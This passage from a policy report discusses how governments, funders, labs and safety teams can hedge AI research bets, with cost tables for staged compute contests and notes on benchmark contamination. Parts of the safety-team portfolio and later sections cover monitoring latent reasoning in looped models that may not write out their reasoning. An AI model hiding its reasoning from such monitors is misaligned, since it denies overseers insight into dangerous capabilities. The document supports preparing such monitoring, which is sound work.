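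Benchmarks can also mislead for reasons unrelated to progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it didn't know this. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping test sets private, adding new questions often and using several indicators. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

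### Portfolios for four kinds of planner

Each planner needs a core commitment that is useful in most futures, a small bet on a less likely future, and a signpost that prompts a review. The portfolios below are illustrative. The government's signpost comes from the low-compute scenario, one of the four described earlier.

| Planner | Core commitment | Small exploratory bet | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
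| Government | Staff who can test any model, and the legal power to do so | Independent measurements of low-compute methods | Independent teams measure a tenfold compute multiplier at three model sizes |
| Research funder | Replications, private test sets and well-tuned baselines | A staged contest between new designs | A design's advantage grows through two increases in scale |
| Laboratory | Better versions of its existing models | 5 percent of training compute for new designs | A matched run above 10^23 FLOP shows a multiplier above 2 |
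| Safety team | Behavioural tests and limits on what agents can do | Monitoring tools for looped models and models that keep learning | A model completes dangerous test tasks without writing out its reasoning |

The government should mainly buy information and the ability to act on it. Capability testing does well in the worked example because it remains useful when training compute no longer indicates danger. The exploratory bet gives officials a better estimate of the probability that most affects their choice.

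A laboratory can bet on a new research direction without delaying its main models much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, giving up 5 percent of it sets those models back by about 12 days, while a method with a compute multiplier of 2 moves them ahead by about 157 days. The bet therefore saves time on average if it has more than a 7 percent chance of finding such a method, ignoring staff costs and the chance that rivals copy it.

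A safety team needs to start work on monitoring latent reasoning earlier than its company's product plans suggest. If it waits until the company adopts latent reasoning, it may have only weeks to build and check a new monitor. Training a small looped model for research would let the team learn from its mistakes before release.

Governments already fund some exploratory research. In 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started Lifelong Learning Machines to develop systems that keep learning during use. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs Scaling Compute, a £42 million programme that aims to cut the hardware cost of training large models more than a thousandfold. The British government also invested in Ineffable Intelligence.

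DARPA's programme, Scaling Compute and the stake in Ineffable are bets on different outcomes. DARPA's programme supported continual learning years before the latest memory designs, but leading products still use frozen weights. If Scaling Compute succeeds, powerful AI could become much cheaper to build, which would weaken rules based on the cost of training. The stake in Ineffable pays off only if that one company succeeds, which could happen even if language models stop improving.

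### Spreading money too thinly

Hedging can leave every project too small to produce a clear result. A method's advantage may appear only in larger models, and a funder that supports 20 teams might not be able to afford a large enough test for any of them.

Tests that start small and grow reduce this problem. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Assume that an hour costs $2.50, that each new design needs an ordinary transformer for comparison, and that tuning doubles the bill. A contest that begins with eight designs would then cost:

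| Size of each main run | Designs tested | Cost per design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 8 | $70,000 | $0.6 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 | $690,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | $6.9 million | $6.9 million |

The staged contest costs about $9.6 million, compared with $62 million for testing all eight designs at every size. Both figures exclude salaries. The $9.6 million is about 2 percent of the compute cost of one frontier training run.

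A contest like this could eliminate a design with a steeper scaling curve too early. The funder should run several smaller tests below 10^22 FLOP and keep a design that is catching up quickly, even if it isn't yet in the top three. It should also repeat the winning tests to guard against lucky results.

This approach doesn't suit robotics or long-term learning, where tests are slow no matter how much compute a funder buys. A small funder may do better to fund one of these neglected problems properly than to give a little money to all seven directions.

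### Bets that fail together

A second bet reduces risk only if it can succeed when the first one fails. Suppose a laboratory's main approach has a 30 percent chance of failing, and its side project has a 20 percent chance of success overall:

| Chance that the side project succeeds if the main approach fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent (independent) | 24 percent |
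| 40 percent | 18 percent |

The side project has the same overall chance of success in all three rows, but it provides no protection in the first. Hybrid attention might be an example. It reduces the compute needed for long contexts, but if pretraining stalls because text runs short, a hybrid model has the same problem. A project on robot data or learning from experience would be a better hedge against that failure.

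Nvidia builds hybrid models, diffusion models and the Cosmos world model, and it has invested in SSI and Ineffable Intelligence. These projects and investments span different methods, but nearly all of them need large numbers of chips. A method that needed far less compute could hurt the whole portfolio, unless cheaper AI led people to use so much more of it that chip sales held up.

Planners can hedge without making their bets fully independent. They can ask what single event would ruin several of the bets, then add at least one that would survive it. Automated AI research is harder to hedge against because it could make many directions succeed at once. Protection in that case has to come from testing and security, which remain useful whichever method the automated researchers improve.

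### Speeding up risky progress

The most serious objection to funding alternative research directions is that it could help create the dangers planners want to prepare for. If a public programme finds a low-compute method and publishes it, the method becomes available to everyone, including people whom compute-based rules would no longer cover.

In the worked example, suppose public funding raises the chance of a low-compute method from 10 to 25 percent, while the chance of a stall stays at 20 percent. The expected cost of relying on compute-based rules then rises from 3.2 to 4.4, and the expected cost with testing stays at 4.2. A government that funds low-compute research should therefore pay for testing first. The calculation leaves out the benefits of cheaper AI, which could be large, but they don't remove the need for safeguards.

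Forecasts can also steer research, even without public funding. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that Moore's Law, which began as an observation about chips, became a target the industry organised itself to meet. An official report that names a promising direction could draw laboratories towards it.

Public grants make the most difference for neglected ideas that no company would otherwise test at scale. They may change little for hybrid attention, since several companies already sell models that use it and may well explore it further without public money.

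Funders can reduce the danger by choosing projects that prepare for new methods without doing much to improve them, such as work on monitoring looped models or testing models that keep learning. They could also require a safety review before each increase in scale and before publication for research that could make dangerous abilities much cheaper to develop. Reviews would slow useful work and might miss some hazards, but a staged contest already has points where reviews could take place.
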